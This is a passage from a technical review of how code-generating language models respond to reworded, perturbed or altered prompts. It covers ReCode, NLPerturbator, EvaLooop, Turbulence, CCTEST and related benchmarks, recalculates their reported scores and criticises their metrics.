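| Variable renamed to `VAR_0` | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Variable renamed to random letters and digits | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| All six together | 71.1% | 93.3% |

For CodeGen-16B-mono on HumanEval, dead code alone produced the same score as all six syntax changes together, as it did for five of the other eight models. The finding that models are most sensitive to syntax changes therefore reflects their sensitivity to dead code. Random capitals and misplaced spaces in the docstring each eliminated 42% of CodeGen-16B-mono's HumanEval successes, about three times as many as the most damaging syntax change other than dead code.

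ReCode's dead code is also unusually misleading. It consists of a loop that runs zero times or a condition that is always false, and the statement inside comes from the neighbouring code. Applied to `count_long`, the transformation could produce this prompt:

```python
    total = 0
    for w in words:
        if False:
            total = total + 1
```

The model still has to write the real condition and the line that adds to `total`. If it treats the inserted block as the real one, it will write only `return total`, and the function will always return 0.

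ReCode gives an example of this kind of failure. The task was to complete a function that reports whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the prompt ended just after the line that checks for duplicates. ReCode inserted `if False: return True` below that line. A 6-billion-parameter version of CodeGen then wrote only `return False`, as though the inserted block had already handled the other case. However, few programmers would leave a line like that exactly where they wanted help.

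Some of the inserted code may make a problem impossible to solve. One example from Wang and colleagues places `if False: break` before a loop rather than inside it. Python cannot run a program with a `break` outside a loop, even in a branch that never executes, so no continuation of that prompt can pass.

Such faulty prompts probably do not account for most of the drop. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model on code that included ReCode's perturbations. They excluded the inserted dead code from the training objective so that the model would learn to handle it without learning to write it. On the two benchmarks combined, with ten seeds, Robust Pass for dead code rose from 3.3% to 41.2%. The ordinary score on half-written code was about 53%. If Zhang and colleagues generated dead code in the same way as the ReCode team, at least 41% of the problems must have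 had a solution in every version.

The size of the gain suggests that the original weakness was narrow. Robust Pass for the docstring group rose only from 20.2% to 23.1%, and for function names it barely changed. Since the same generator produced both the training and test perturbations, the model may only have learned to recognise ReCode's inserted blocks.

Newer models from 2023 had the same weakness before any such training. Zhang and colleagues measured a syntax drop of 93% for StarCoder and 84% for WizardCoder. *TREAT* (2025) reports that every model tested lost accuracy under changes that preserved the code's behaviour, and that misleading comments had the largest effect, a drop of 20%. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were noticeably more robust.

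### The human check

A fall in score is evidence of poor robustness only if the perturbed prompt has the same meaning as the original. Wang and colleagues had five software engineers with Python experience rate 150 pairs of original and perturbed prompts, 100 from MBPP and 50 from HumanEval. The engineers gave a pair 1 if the meaning was the same, 0.5 if it had changed slightly and 0 if it had changed completely. The average rating was 0.92 on both benchmarks, and for 90% of the pairs at least three of the five engineers gave a 1.

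The engineers also rated single prompts for naturalness, with 0.5 meaning possible but rare. Original prompts averaged 0.92, while perturbed ones averaged 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the fall to typing errors and random capitals. The raters agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.52 for meaning and 0.36 for naturalness on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

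If 90% of perturbed prompts keep their original meaning, that is a good result for a test that uses one per problem, but it is less reassuring when a model must succeed on all 38. If each prompt had an independent 10% chance of changing the meaning, only about 2% of problems would keep their meaning in all 38 versions. The true share must be higher, because errors cluster in a few transformations, and a slight change in meaning often leaves the same programs correct. CodeGen-16B-mono alone solved 13% of the HumanEval problems in every docstring version, well above that 2%.

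Still, some of the measured drop probably comes from faulty prompts, and the human check is too small to show how much. It covered 150 pairs across 28 transformations, about five for each. Wang and colleagues also calculated automatic similarity scores, but these are a poor substitute. One score rated the similarity of the function names `intersperse` and `intErspErse` at only 0.21 out of 1, although a programmer would recognize them as the same word.

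### The arithmetic of worst-case scores

Even a reliable model can get a low Robust Pass. Three of the ten docstring transformations are deterministic and produce one version each. The other seven produce five versions each, one per seed, which brings the total to 38. The table shows how often a model would succeed on every version if each attempt were independent.

| Success rate per version | 10 versions | 38 versions | 50 versions |
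|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 68% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 14% | 8% |

Measured by worst-case correctness, a model that handles 95 of 100 reworded requests correctly looks as if it nearly always fails, although a programmer who writes one request would get correct code about 95% of the time. The format group has only 10 versions, so its milder results in ReCode may be partly due to the model having fewer chances to fail.

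In practice, failures under different transformations are far from independent. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 50 HumanEval problems originally, and between 29 and 51 under each of the ten docstring transformations. If the transformations had caused failures independently, the model would have solved only about 2 of the 50 in every version, but it solved 21. It seems to have solved some problems however the request was worded, and others only under some wordings. The group score counts a problem that the model failed in one of the 38 versions the same as a problem it failed in all 38.

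ReCode also does not measure the true worst case, because it tests randomly drawn versions and does not search for the most harmful one. Wang and colleagues tried one to ten random seeds and found that the drop grew with more seeds before it began to level off, especially for docstrings and syntax. They settled on five because the amount of testing rises in proportion to the number of seeds.

Sampling noise also builds up across versions. If a model solves a problem in 90% of its samples regardless of the wording, five independent samples, one for each of five versions, will all be correct with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Robust Drop would then be about 34%.

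The main ReCode results avoid this by using greedy decoding, but an additional experiment may show the same effect. With perturbed function names, CodeGen-16B-mono had a Robust Drop of 40% on HumanEval with one seed and 100 samples per prompt. The drop was only 30% with five seeds and greedy decoding, even though that test used many more versions. To separate noise from a real effect of wording, a tester could measure Robust Pass on several identical copies of the original prompt and compare it with Robust Pass on the perturbed versions.

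### Later uses of the scores

ReCode's measures are still in use. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reports Robust Pass and Robust Drop on the HumanEval part of ReCode with five seeds, and *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) applies Robust Pass to translation from C to Rust.

Scores from different papers can be hard to compare. *Granite Code Models* (2024), IBM's paper on its own models, reports a Robust Pass on HumanEval's syntax group of 60.4% for StarCoder2-15B and 59.2% for IBM's largest model. The best result in the original ReCode tests was 15.9%. Better models surely explain part of the difference, but how a tester combines the transformations can matter just as much. Averaging CodeGen-16B-mono's six syntax scores, instead of requiring success on all six transformations, would raise its result from 15.9% to 44.8%.

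The report on Granite also gives every model in its comparison higher scores for syntax than for docstrings. The syntax prompts include half of the solution, so the higher scores do not mean that the models handled syntax changes better.

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) uses a similar formula without taking the worst case. Its "relative degradation" is the fall from pass@k on the original prompts to pass@k on the perturbed ones, divided by the original score. If a model solved every original problem and had an independent 95% chance of solving each perturbed version, its relative degradation would be 5%, while its Robust Drop over 38 versions would be 86%.

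## Later tests of code generated from descriptions

ReCode made most of its changes with simple rules and tested models from 2022. Later studies used rewordings closer to what programmers write, changed the numbers in a problem, moved to other programming languages, fed a model's own descriptions back to it and turned problems into stories. Most report average scores instead of ReCode's worst case over many versions, so the drops they report look much smaller.

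### Rewording the request

Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*, tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on Codex at the time. They collected 892 Java methods from 33 open-source projects, each with tests that ran at least 75% of its statements. They deleted each method's body, kept the rest of the file and had Copilot generate the body twice, once from the first sentence of the original description and once from a paraphrase of it. Four of the authors wrote the paraphrases by hand.

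Copilot wrote different code for 408 of the 892 methods, or 46%. That figure is weak evidence of a problem, because two programs can differ in their text and still do the same thing. The test results are more informative:

| | Paraphrase: passes | Paraphrase: does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original: passes | 98 | 14 |
| Original: does not pass | 24 | 756 |

The paper's abstract gives the effect on correctness as "±28%". This is the number of methods that passed under only one wording (38) divided by the number that passed under at least one (136). The 38 are about 4% of all the methods, and the paraphrases did slightly better than the originals. Copilot had only one attempt per description, so some of the 38 changes may be run-to-run variation.

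The team also tried two automatic ways of paraphrasing the descriptions and checked the results by hand. PEGASUS, a neural paraphrasing model, kept the meaning of 75% of the descriptions, and machine translation into French and back kept that of 77%. Without the manual check, about a quarter of the PEGASUS paraphrases would have given Copilot a different task from the original.

In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which wording changes occur in practice. They took 25 kinds of change from earlier papers and their own experience, and asked 52 people who had used language models to write code whether each was realistic. "Yes" was the most common answer for 18 of the changes, with support from 50% for repeated words to 96% for synonyms. Over 70% of respondents rejected random character replacement and three kinds of letter shuffling, all of which earlier robustness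 studies had used.

Chen and colleagues then wrote a program to apply the 18 changes, plus three combinations of them, to HumanEval and 427 MBPP problems. Two authors checked every altered prompt and rewrote the bad ones. Synonym replacements needed the most rewriting. Only 21% of the automatic ones in HumanEval looked natural, and one changed "odd", as in odd numbers, to "queer".

Six open models, all from 2023 or earlier, generated 15 programs per prompt at a temperature of 0.2. The table shows pass@1 for the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama.

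| Change | Example | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Write a function to find" | 30.5% | 49.6% |
| Space inside a word | "Write a func tion" | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Keyboard typo | "Writr a function" | 29.6% | 47.8% |
| Extra capital | "WRite a function" | 29.2% | 50.7% |
| Synonym | "find" becomes "locate" | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Rephrased sentence | "Given a list of numbers, print…" | 28.6% | 48.5% |
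| Request as a question | "Can you print…?" | 29.8% | 46.0% |
| Average of all 21 changes | | 29.4% | 48.5% |

Code Llama lost 1.1 points on each benchmark, and the six models together lost about 0.9. The abstract gives larger average decreases of 4.8% and 6.1%, but these are relative decreases for only one change, turning the request into a question. Several differences in the table are small enough to be sampling noise.

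A small average drop in performance can include failures that programmers would find hard to predict. When Chen and colleagues repeated the word "it" in a request to count distinct characters regardless of case, StarCoder's program no longer converted the text to lower case and failed.

*Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger set of 12,834 variants, made by applying ten kinds of change to HumanEval's 164 prompts. Six of the changes put typos or synonyms into the function name, the variable names or the description. For two others, GPT-4o paraphrased the description or tried to make it more accurate. The last two added or removed examples. Five models wrote ten programs per variant at a temperature of 0.8. The newest model was Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024.

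Paraphrasing lowered average pass@1 from 68.0% to 60.1% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, from 57.6% to 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 22.0% to 19.0% for Code Llama 7B. These drops are larger than those in NLPerturbator, perhaps because GPT-4o rewrote whole descriptions and nobody seems to have checked that the meaning stayed the same. Replacing variable names with synonyms slightly raised the scores of DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.1 but lowered Code Llama's to 16.2%.

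Three of the ten changes alter how much information the model receives, so they aren't clean tests of robustness. One removes examples, another supplies up to ten input-output pairs from the unit tests as examples, and the third has GPT-4o make the description more accurate by filling in details from the function's signature and examples. Code Llama's score rose from 22.0% to 41.7% on these more accurate descriptions, while the other four models did worse than on the originals. Wang and colleagues don't explain the jump, which looks more like an anomaly than a benefit of clearer wording.

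Wang and colleagues also introduced a measure called Mutation Bias, which is the average absolute change in the number of correct programs across variants. They treat the fact that it is never zero as evidence that changing the prompt affects correctness, but random variation would keep it above zero even if every variant were identical to the original. If a prompt succeeds half of the time, two sets of ten programs generated from it will differ by about 1.8 successes on average, or 18 percentage points. DeepSeek-Coder's Mutation Bias ranged from 8.8 to 18.3 points, so noise could account for much of it.

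Newer models mostly handle superficial changes to the prompt well. *EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with greedy decoding on MBPP+ prompts rewritten in three ways: put entirely in capitals, given labels such as "Task" and "Test Case", or padded with extra instructions. The table shows pass@1 for six models.

| Model | Original | Capitals | Labels | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
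| o4-mini | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | 78.9% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.7% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 76.2% | 75.9% | 75.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 64.6% | 29.1% | 1.1% | 63.8% |
| Codestral-22B | 60.7% | 64.8% | 70.6% | 66.9% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that such attacks barely affect models that were further trained to follow instructions. That holds for the strongest models here, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had this training too and lost over 20 points to padding. DeepSeek-Coder's score fell so far, to 1.1%, that the labels may have changed the format of its answers so that the test program could no longer run them. The scores alone don't show whether the cause was the format or faulty logic.

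### Changing the numbers in a problem

Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson (2023), in *Turbulence*, changed numbers or strings in a problem and kept the rest of the wording fixed. One of their templates asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list between positions p1 and p2, inclusive. Setting p1 to 1 and p2 to 8 gives one instance. They wrote 60 templates from scratch, so that models could not have seen the problems in training, and made 100 instances of each. To judge an answer, they ran fixed tests and compared its results with those of a reference solution on random inputs.

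Five models, all from 2023 or earlier, answered every instance five times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 300,000 answers. The table shows how many of the 60 templates fell into each category at temperature 0 for GPT-4 and for a compressed 13-billion-parameter Code Llama.

| Category | Meaning | GPT-4 | Code Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect success | Every answer was correct | 26 | 2 |
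| Random failure | Some answers were wrong, but no instance failed all five times | 7 | 0 |
| Consistent failure | Some answers were correct, but at least one instance failed all five times | 24 | 33 |
| Perfect failure | No answer was correct | 3 | 25 |

GPT-4 was right 84.8% of the time overall, yet it solved fewer than half of the templates completely. In another example, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama wrote a correct function to add up the first 51 multiples of a given number, but it consistently failed when asked for the first 56, adding up the multiples no larger than 56 instead.

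This kind of failure differs from sensitivity to wording because each instance is a different task. Paraphrasing a request should leave the same programs correct, but changing 51 to 56 makes a previously correct program wrong, so the model has to produce a new one. Failing on 56 is therefore evidence that the model does not apply a method reliably across values, not that it would have failed on another wording of the request with 51. A model could give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of the request with 56, which would make it stable under rewording but still unable to solve the whole template.

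Honarvar and colleagues expect all instances of a template to be about equally hard, but some of their examples suggest otherwise. In one instance, GPT-4 had to write a program that counts the subsets of size 54 in a set, and its program listed every subset before counting them. This takes too long for sets of more than about 60 elements, although the same approach would work for subsets of size 2. Another instance asks for the list elements strictly between index 0 and index 1, so the right answer is always an empty list. A model may fail on such an instance because the request is strange.

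Chance can also produce consistent failures. A model that solves each instance of a template half of the time, independently in each run, will fail all five runs on about three of the 100 instances. Nearly every such template would count as a consistent failure, even though no particular number causes the model to fail. At temperature 0, the five runs are nearly identical, so repeating them adds little evidence. Honarvar and colleagues acknowledge that more runs would strengthen the case.

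### Other programming languages

ReCode tested only Python. In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) adapted its perturbations (29 by their count) to Java, C++ and JavaScript. They also translated the larger test sets of HumanEval+ into these languages. As in Python, the extra tests exposed faults that the original ones missed. For example, one Java function should have returned a list's distinct elements in sorted order but never sorted them.

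One of the six models, CodeGen-6B-multi from 2022, generated a correct JavaScript function for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. After a typo changed the function's name from `greatestCommonDivisor` to `grewtestCommonDivisor`, the model generated a loop that subtracts one number from the other and then returns the second number unchanged. The docstring still described the task in full, so a programmer would have understood what to write despite the typo.

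All six models lost accuracy in all three languages, but the size of the loss depended on both the language and the change. Results from Python alone are a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose in other languages. Changes affecting the meaning of words reduced accuracy at least as much as changes to syntax, whereas in ReCode the syntax changes reduced it most, mainly because they included dead code.

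Larger models were not reliably more robust, and in several cases they were less robust than smaller ones. This fits ReCode's results for CodeGen, where the larger model lost about the same share of its successes as the smaller one.

Rabbi and colleagues also had a language model repair the altered docstrings before passing them to the code model. The repair helped only slightly with simple changes such as typos, and sometimes made results worse when the changes affected word meaning. One likely reason is that typos are easy to recognise and correct, while a badly chosen synonym leaves a normal-looking sentence, so the repairing model has to guess the original meaning. A wrong guess can take the docstring further from the intended task.

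### Feeding a model its own descriptions

The main test that Fang and colleagues built, EvaLooop, makes no deliberate changes to the prompt after the first step. Instead, the model rewrites the task itself:

1. The model writes a program from a description in MBPP+.
2. The tests run the program. If it fails, the loop ends.
3. If it passes, the model writes a new description of its own program.
4. The new description becomes the prompt for the next loop, up to a limit of ten.

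Fang and colleagues summarise the results in a measure called Average Sustainable Loops:

ASL = (Σ nᵢ × i² × sᵢ) / (M × T)

The sum runs over i from 1 to M, the maximum number of loops (here 10), and T is the number of tasks. nᵢ is the number of tasks for which the model succeeds in exactly i loops, and sᵢ is their average similarity score, between 0 and 1. If the model succeeds in all ten loops, the task's similarity score is 1. If the model fails earlier, GPT-4 Turbo rates how similar the last successful description is to the one that led to the failure. Each successful loop counts as 1, except the last, which gets that rating, and the task's score is the average over the loops.

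Fang and colleagues tested 96 models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. The newest, including GLM-4.5, date from mid-2025. Claude Opus 4 scored highest (7.786), followed by the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B (7.689), and deepseek-coder-6.7b-instruct scored lowest (1.107). Pass@1 typically fell by 2.65 to 47.62 percentage points over ten loops.

The measure squares i, so it isn't an average number of loops, despite its name. Suppose all similarity scores are 1. A model that lasts five loops on every task scores 25/10, or 2.5. A model that lasts ten loops on half of the tasks and fails immediately on the rest scores 0.5 × 100/10, or 5. Both models average five loops per task, but the second scores twice as high.

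ASL also mixes robustness with ordinary ability. A task that the model fails at the start adds nothing to the sum, so a model that solves 80% of the original tasks can't score more than 8, even if it never fails any of those tasks afterwards. Dividing a model's ASL by this maximum gives a rough measure of how well it keeps solving the tasks it solved at the start.

| Model | Original pass@1 | ASL | Ceiling | ASL as a share of the ceiling |
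|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | 78.9% | 7.689 | 7.89 | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.7% | 7.355 | 7.67 | 96% |
| o3-mini | 81.5% | 7.456 | 8.15 | 91% |
| Codestral-22B | 60.7% | 5.443 | 6.07 | 90% |
| o4-mini | 81.8% | 7.317 | 8.18 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 2.640 | 5.86 | 45% |

On this measure, GPT-4.1 overtakes o3-mini, and Codestral does about as well as o4-mini, although by ASL they rank 62nd and ninth. Fang and colleagues stress that 88 of the 96 models change rank between pass@1 and ASL. But they report that only about one in ten pairs of models changes order, so the ASL ranking still largely follows pass@1.

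A low score can also come from poor descriptions rather than poor programming. In one task, o3-mini had to check whether a list of numbers forms a complete consecutive sequence, and its first program correctly rejected lists with duplicates. By the fifth loop, o3-mini described the task only as checking whether the list contained "an unbroken sequence of consecutive integers" from its minimum to its maximum. The next program accepted duplicates and failed. Fang and colleagues call the two descriptions equivalent, but the later one doesn't mention duplicates, so the program may be a reasonable interpretation of an incomplete description. Checking each description separately would show which step went wrong, though descriptions are difficult to score.

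Fang and colleagues want to distinguish gradual drift in the descriptions from a sudden failure after almost no change. A sudden failure seems worse for robustness, but its higher similarity score raises ASL.

The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also hurt models that reason at length before writing code. The original Qwen3-235B, which does this by default, scored 3.933, while the later version, which answers directly, scored 7.689. The original's initial pass@1 was also poor, which would make sense if the limit often cut off its answers.

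Fang and colleagues also built a version that translates a program from Python through PHP, Ruby, JavaScript and Perl and back to Python. This avoids the problem of vague descriptions, because tests check the program after each translation. Across 16 models, pass@1 fell by 32% to 54%, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had the highest ASL, 2.89.

### Stories, distractions and step-by-step reasoning

*CHAIN-OF-CODE COLLAPSE* (Roh, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that reason before answering ignore irrelevant details, using 100 programming puzzles from the practice site LeetCode. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each puzzle in seven ways, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated from 1 to 10 how well the rewrites preserved the original logic. The newest models tested were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025.

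| Rewrite | What changes | Preservation score |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | The task becomes part of a story | 8.89 |
| Gamification | The task becomes a challenge for players or robots | 8.01 |
| Domain shift | "Array of integers" becomes "daily revenue" | 7.07 |
| Example perturbation | The worked examples change | 6.71 |
| Distracting constraints | The prompt gains an extra condition | 3.82 |
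| Soft negation | "Increasing" becomes "non-decreasing" | 2.56 |
| Hard negation | "Maximize" becomes "minimize" | 1.83 |

Only the stories and games are clearly meant to leave the task unchanged, and even there an 8-billion-parameter model did the rewriting. Roh and colleagues call the distracting constraints logically inert, but one of their examples is "input is a palindrome". A program that works only on palindromes would satisfy that request but fail the original tests. A general solution would pass, so the problem remains solvable, but the constraint changes which programs count as correct.

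The two negations change the task, but Roh and colleagues found that many tests still expected the original answers, so a model could fail by following the new instructions or pass by ignoring them. Under hard negation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 95.0% to 42.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 90.0% to 15.0%, but these figures measure neither robustness nor the ability to follow a reversed instruction.

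The paper's headline results, a loss of 42.1 points and a gain of 35.3, come from a table of overall scores that conflicts with the paper's own breakdown by difficulty. The original scores imply that the set has 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems, which makes it possible to recalculate the totals.

| Model and rewrite | Original | Reported overall | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, distracting constraints | 90% | 47.9% | 26% |
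| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, storytelling | 90% | 63.4% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, distracting constraints | 95% | 95.5% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, storytelling | 95% | 97.4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, example perturbation | 19% | 54.3% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, storytelling | 19% | 44.7% | 22% |

In the recalculated figures, most of the apparent benefit of stories disappears and Claude's losses grow. If the breakdown is right, faulty rewrites can't explain most of those losses, because Gemini solved at least 64 of the distracting-constraint problems that Claude failed. Roh and colleagues describe cases where Claude restated a rewritten problem correctly and then wrote code for a simpler one. They don't establish why Claude did this so often and Gemini so rarely.

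In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reasoning by running the same models with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Comparing different models can't isolate this effect because they differ in many other ways. The study covered six models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct from 2024, on MHPP and BigCodeBench, two benchmarks harder than HumanEval. It changed characters, words or sentences only in the docstrings of the prompts.

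Chain-of-thought prompting did not consistently improve accuracy or robustness. Its effect depended on the model, the task and how explicit the prompt was. With this prompting, models were more robust to restructured sentences than to low-level noise such as stray capitals. Stray capitals are the clearest example of a change that doesn't alter the task, whereas changing a word or sentence may alter the meaning.

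One of their examples is a scheduling problem in which each task has a start time and a duration. Given the original prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder planned to put every task in a queue ordered by duration. When the description contained irregular capitals, it planned to simulate the passage of time instead. Neither program looks correct, because the first ignores the start times and the second, as printed, never removes finished tasks from its list. The example is therefore evidence that the model's reasoning is unstable, but it does not show that the capitals turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

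Liu and colleagues also checked whether a model's uncertainty about its early tokens could predict failure. In a random pair of one failed and one successful answer, the failed one had higher uncertainty only about 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is too weak to serve as a warning on its own, but they found uncertainty useful for locating where the reasoning began to change.

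## Tests of code completion

In code completion, the code a tester changes becomes part of the finished program, so a change such as renaming `total` to `VAR_0` can also change the correct continuation.

CodeFort (Zhang et al.) defines such context-sensitive changes formally. Let x be the prompt, y a correct continuation, and T(x) and T(y) the results of applying the change T to each. T is context-sensitive if T(x) followed by y fails but T(x) followed by T(y) is correct. T is context-free if T(x) followed by y is still a correct program, as when a synonym replaces a word in the description.

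When a benchmark compares the model's line with the programmer's original line, a tester who renames a variable in the prompt also has to rename it in the original line. Running the completed code, as ReCode does, avoids this, but a line from the middle of a large project often can't run on its own.

### CCTEST: comparing completions with each other

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CCTEST*, tried to find errors without tests or a reference. They assumed that prompts with nearly the same structure should lead to completions that look nearly the same. Their method has six steps:

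1. Take the first half of a Python function as the prompt.
2. Make up to nine variants of it. Four rename a parameter or a local variable, and two insert dead code. The other three add a print statement, rewrite `a += b` as `a = a + b`, or lengthen a condition without changing its value.
3. Have the model complete the original prompt and every variant.
4. Measure how similar each pair of completions is, based on the number of character edits needed to turn one into the other.
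5. Flag a completion as an outlier if its similarity to a set number of the others is below the median for the group.
6. To repair the output, discard the outliers and calculate the average similarity of the remaining pairs. Return the completion whose own average similarity to the others is closest to that figure.

The last step returns the completion whose average similarity to the others is closest to the overall average, rather than the one that most resembles the rest. If three completions have average similarities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the overall average is 0.75, so the rule picks the second one.

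Li and colleagues made 19,898 variants of 2,910 functions taken from LeetCode solutions and the public code collection CodeSearchNet. They tested GitHub Copilot and seven open models with at most 6 billion parameters, including GPT-J and two versions of CodeGen. All eight systems date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

At the strictest setting, CCTEST flagged 33,540 of 182,464 completions (18%) as outliers. (The "around 18K test inputs" in the paper's abstract can't be the total.) Copilot had the lowest rate, 11%. CCTEST flagged about 13% of the completions of original prompts and 19% of the completions of variants, which suggests that much of the inconsistency did not depend on whether the tester had changed the prompt.

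Li and colleagues describe the flagged cases as errors. Two of them checked 800 of these cases by hand and agreed with 86% of the flags, but they judged whether a completion was inconsistent with the others, not whether it worked. In most of the false alarms, one completion differed slightly from the rest, which were identical. The method is prone to this mistake because it compares each completion with the median of its own group, however similar the completions are.

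The strictest setting also doesn't match its description. It supposedly counts a completion as an outlier only if it has low similarity to nine others, which is possible only if all nine changes apply to the function. One of the changes applied to only 38 of the 613 LeetCode functions. With ten completions per function, each model could have had at most 380 outliers on LeetCode, but the paper reports up to 1,079. The software must count outliers in some other way, and the total of 33,540 is hard to interpret without knowing how.

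Repair raised the average BLEU score by 40% and edit similarity by 67% relative to the original scores. Both metrics compare the completion with the second half of the real function. Twelve developers and researchers also rated a sample of 60 cases, and the average rating rose from 2.32 to 3.16 out of 5. Completing all the variants of one function took about 82 seconds of GPU time, which is far too long for suggestions that appear as a programmer types.

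The similarity scores are weaker evidence than the ratings. Li and colleagues measure the benefit of repair by similarity to the original code, but they reject that code as a standard for finding errors because Copilot solved one problem correctly in a different way from the original programmer. A repaired completion may also come from a variant and contain a name such as `LocalVar1`, which would make the completion crash in the programmer's own file. They describe no step for changing such names back.

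### Whether consistent completions are better

As Li and colleagues acknowledge, their method can miss a mistake that appears in every completion. Such mistakes are likely when a model has learned a faulty line from its training data. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code that came before each faulty line in 546 real Java bugs, then compared each model's next line with the faulty and corrected versions.

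On average, the models wrote 149 buggy lines and 151 correct ones. Of the buggy lines, 44% were identical to the historical bug, rising to 83% for GPT-4o. GPT-4 was correct 12.27% of the time on this bug-prone code, compared with 29.85% on ordinary code. Guo and colleagues also tried post-processing the models' output, which made completions more consistent but did not significantly reduce errors.

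More recent evidence gives the assumption some support. In *CARET*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a 1.3-billion-parameter model complete the same prompt several times and counted how many samples agreed. When at least 90% of the samples agreed, the most common line matched the programmer's line on 72% to 89% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. When at most 20% agreed, it matched on only 2% to 8%. The prompts were repeated rather than altered, but the principle is the same.

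Agreement among samples is less reliable for choosing an answer. In one set of tasks, taking the most common of ten samples gave 24.6% exact matches, slightly below the 25.3% from a single greedy completion. But the average gains Wang and colleagues report across 18 combinations of model and benchmark imply that voting beat greedy decoding by about 5.5 points. Consistent completions are better on average, but the most common one can still be wrong. In one example, most samples ended in `get_by_id(1)`, while the correct line was `get_by_id(order1.id)`. The code after the cursor referred to `order1.id`, and CARET found the correct line by checking which candidate made that later code most probable.

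Similarity to the original code can also rise while correctness falls. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read without changing what it does. Each model first tried to restore the code, then did the task. On completion, pass@1 was 10.5 percentage points lower with restored prompts than with the original ones, while CodeBLEU, the similarity score, was 5 points higher.

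That study is mainly about translation and reports its completion results briefly. It compares restored prompts with plain ones, so it doesn't show how well models complete code that is still obfuscated. The prompts came from HumanEval, so they contained little code to obfuscate.

### Changes that the completion should follow

CCTEST rewards a model for producing similar completions, even when the right completion has changed. Suppose the prompt for `count_long` ends with `if len(w) > n:`. The next line should add 1 to `total`. A tester can reverse the condition:

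```python
    total = 0
    for w in words:
        if len(w) <= n:
```

The next line should now skip the word, for example with `continue`, and the counting has to come later. A model that writes `total = total + 1` after both conditions is consistent, but its second function counts the wrong words.

In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) rewrote complete Python solutions without changing their behaviour and confirmed that they still passed the tests. They then cut the original and rewritten versions at the same place, had a model complete both, and ran unit tests on the results. In one problem, the code had to add the larger of two neighbouring numbers. StarCoder wrote the same two branches whether the condition was `>` or `<=`, so the `<=` version added the smaller number.

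They measured the effect of a change as

effect = average of |A(changed) − A(original)|

where A is 1 if the completed program passes and 0 if it fails. The average leaves out problems that the model failed in both versions. The table shows two of the ten models on CodeContests, a set of competition problems.

| Change | What the continuation must do | Code Llama 7B | Code Llama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
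| Swap two independent statements | Stay the same | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Give variables random names | Use the new names | 22.2% | 16.5% |
| Shuffle names among variables | Use the shuffled names | 21.6% | 18.1% |
| Rename a variable from its second assignment onwards | Use the later name | 20.2% | 26.6% |
| Reverse a condition | Swap the two branches | 27.0% | 32.0% |

For all ten models, the only change that didn't alter the correct continuation had the smallest effect on these problems. Hooda and colleagues conclude that larger models generally understand these concepts better, but the larger Code Llama did worse on the last two changes.

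The formula counts a switch from wrong to right the same as one from right to wrong, so the paper's conclusion overstates the results when it describes them as accuracy drops of up to 33%. The model's familiarity with each operator may also explain part of the effect. In StarCoder's training data, `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` changed correctness by 16.9%, while the reverse replacement changed it by only 1.5%. If the model had simply failed to understand conditions, it should have had similar trouble with both replacements.

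The models tested are from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful because it can detect a model that ignores the code it is continuing. Such a model would score well on any test that rewards only stable output.

### Completion in a real editor

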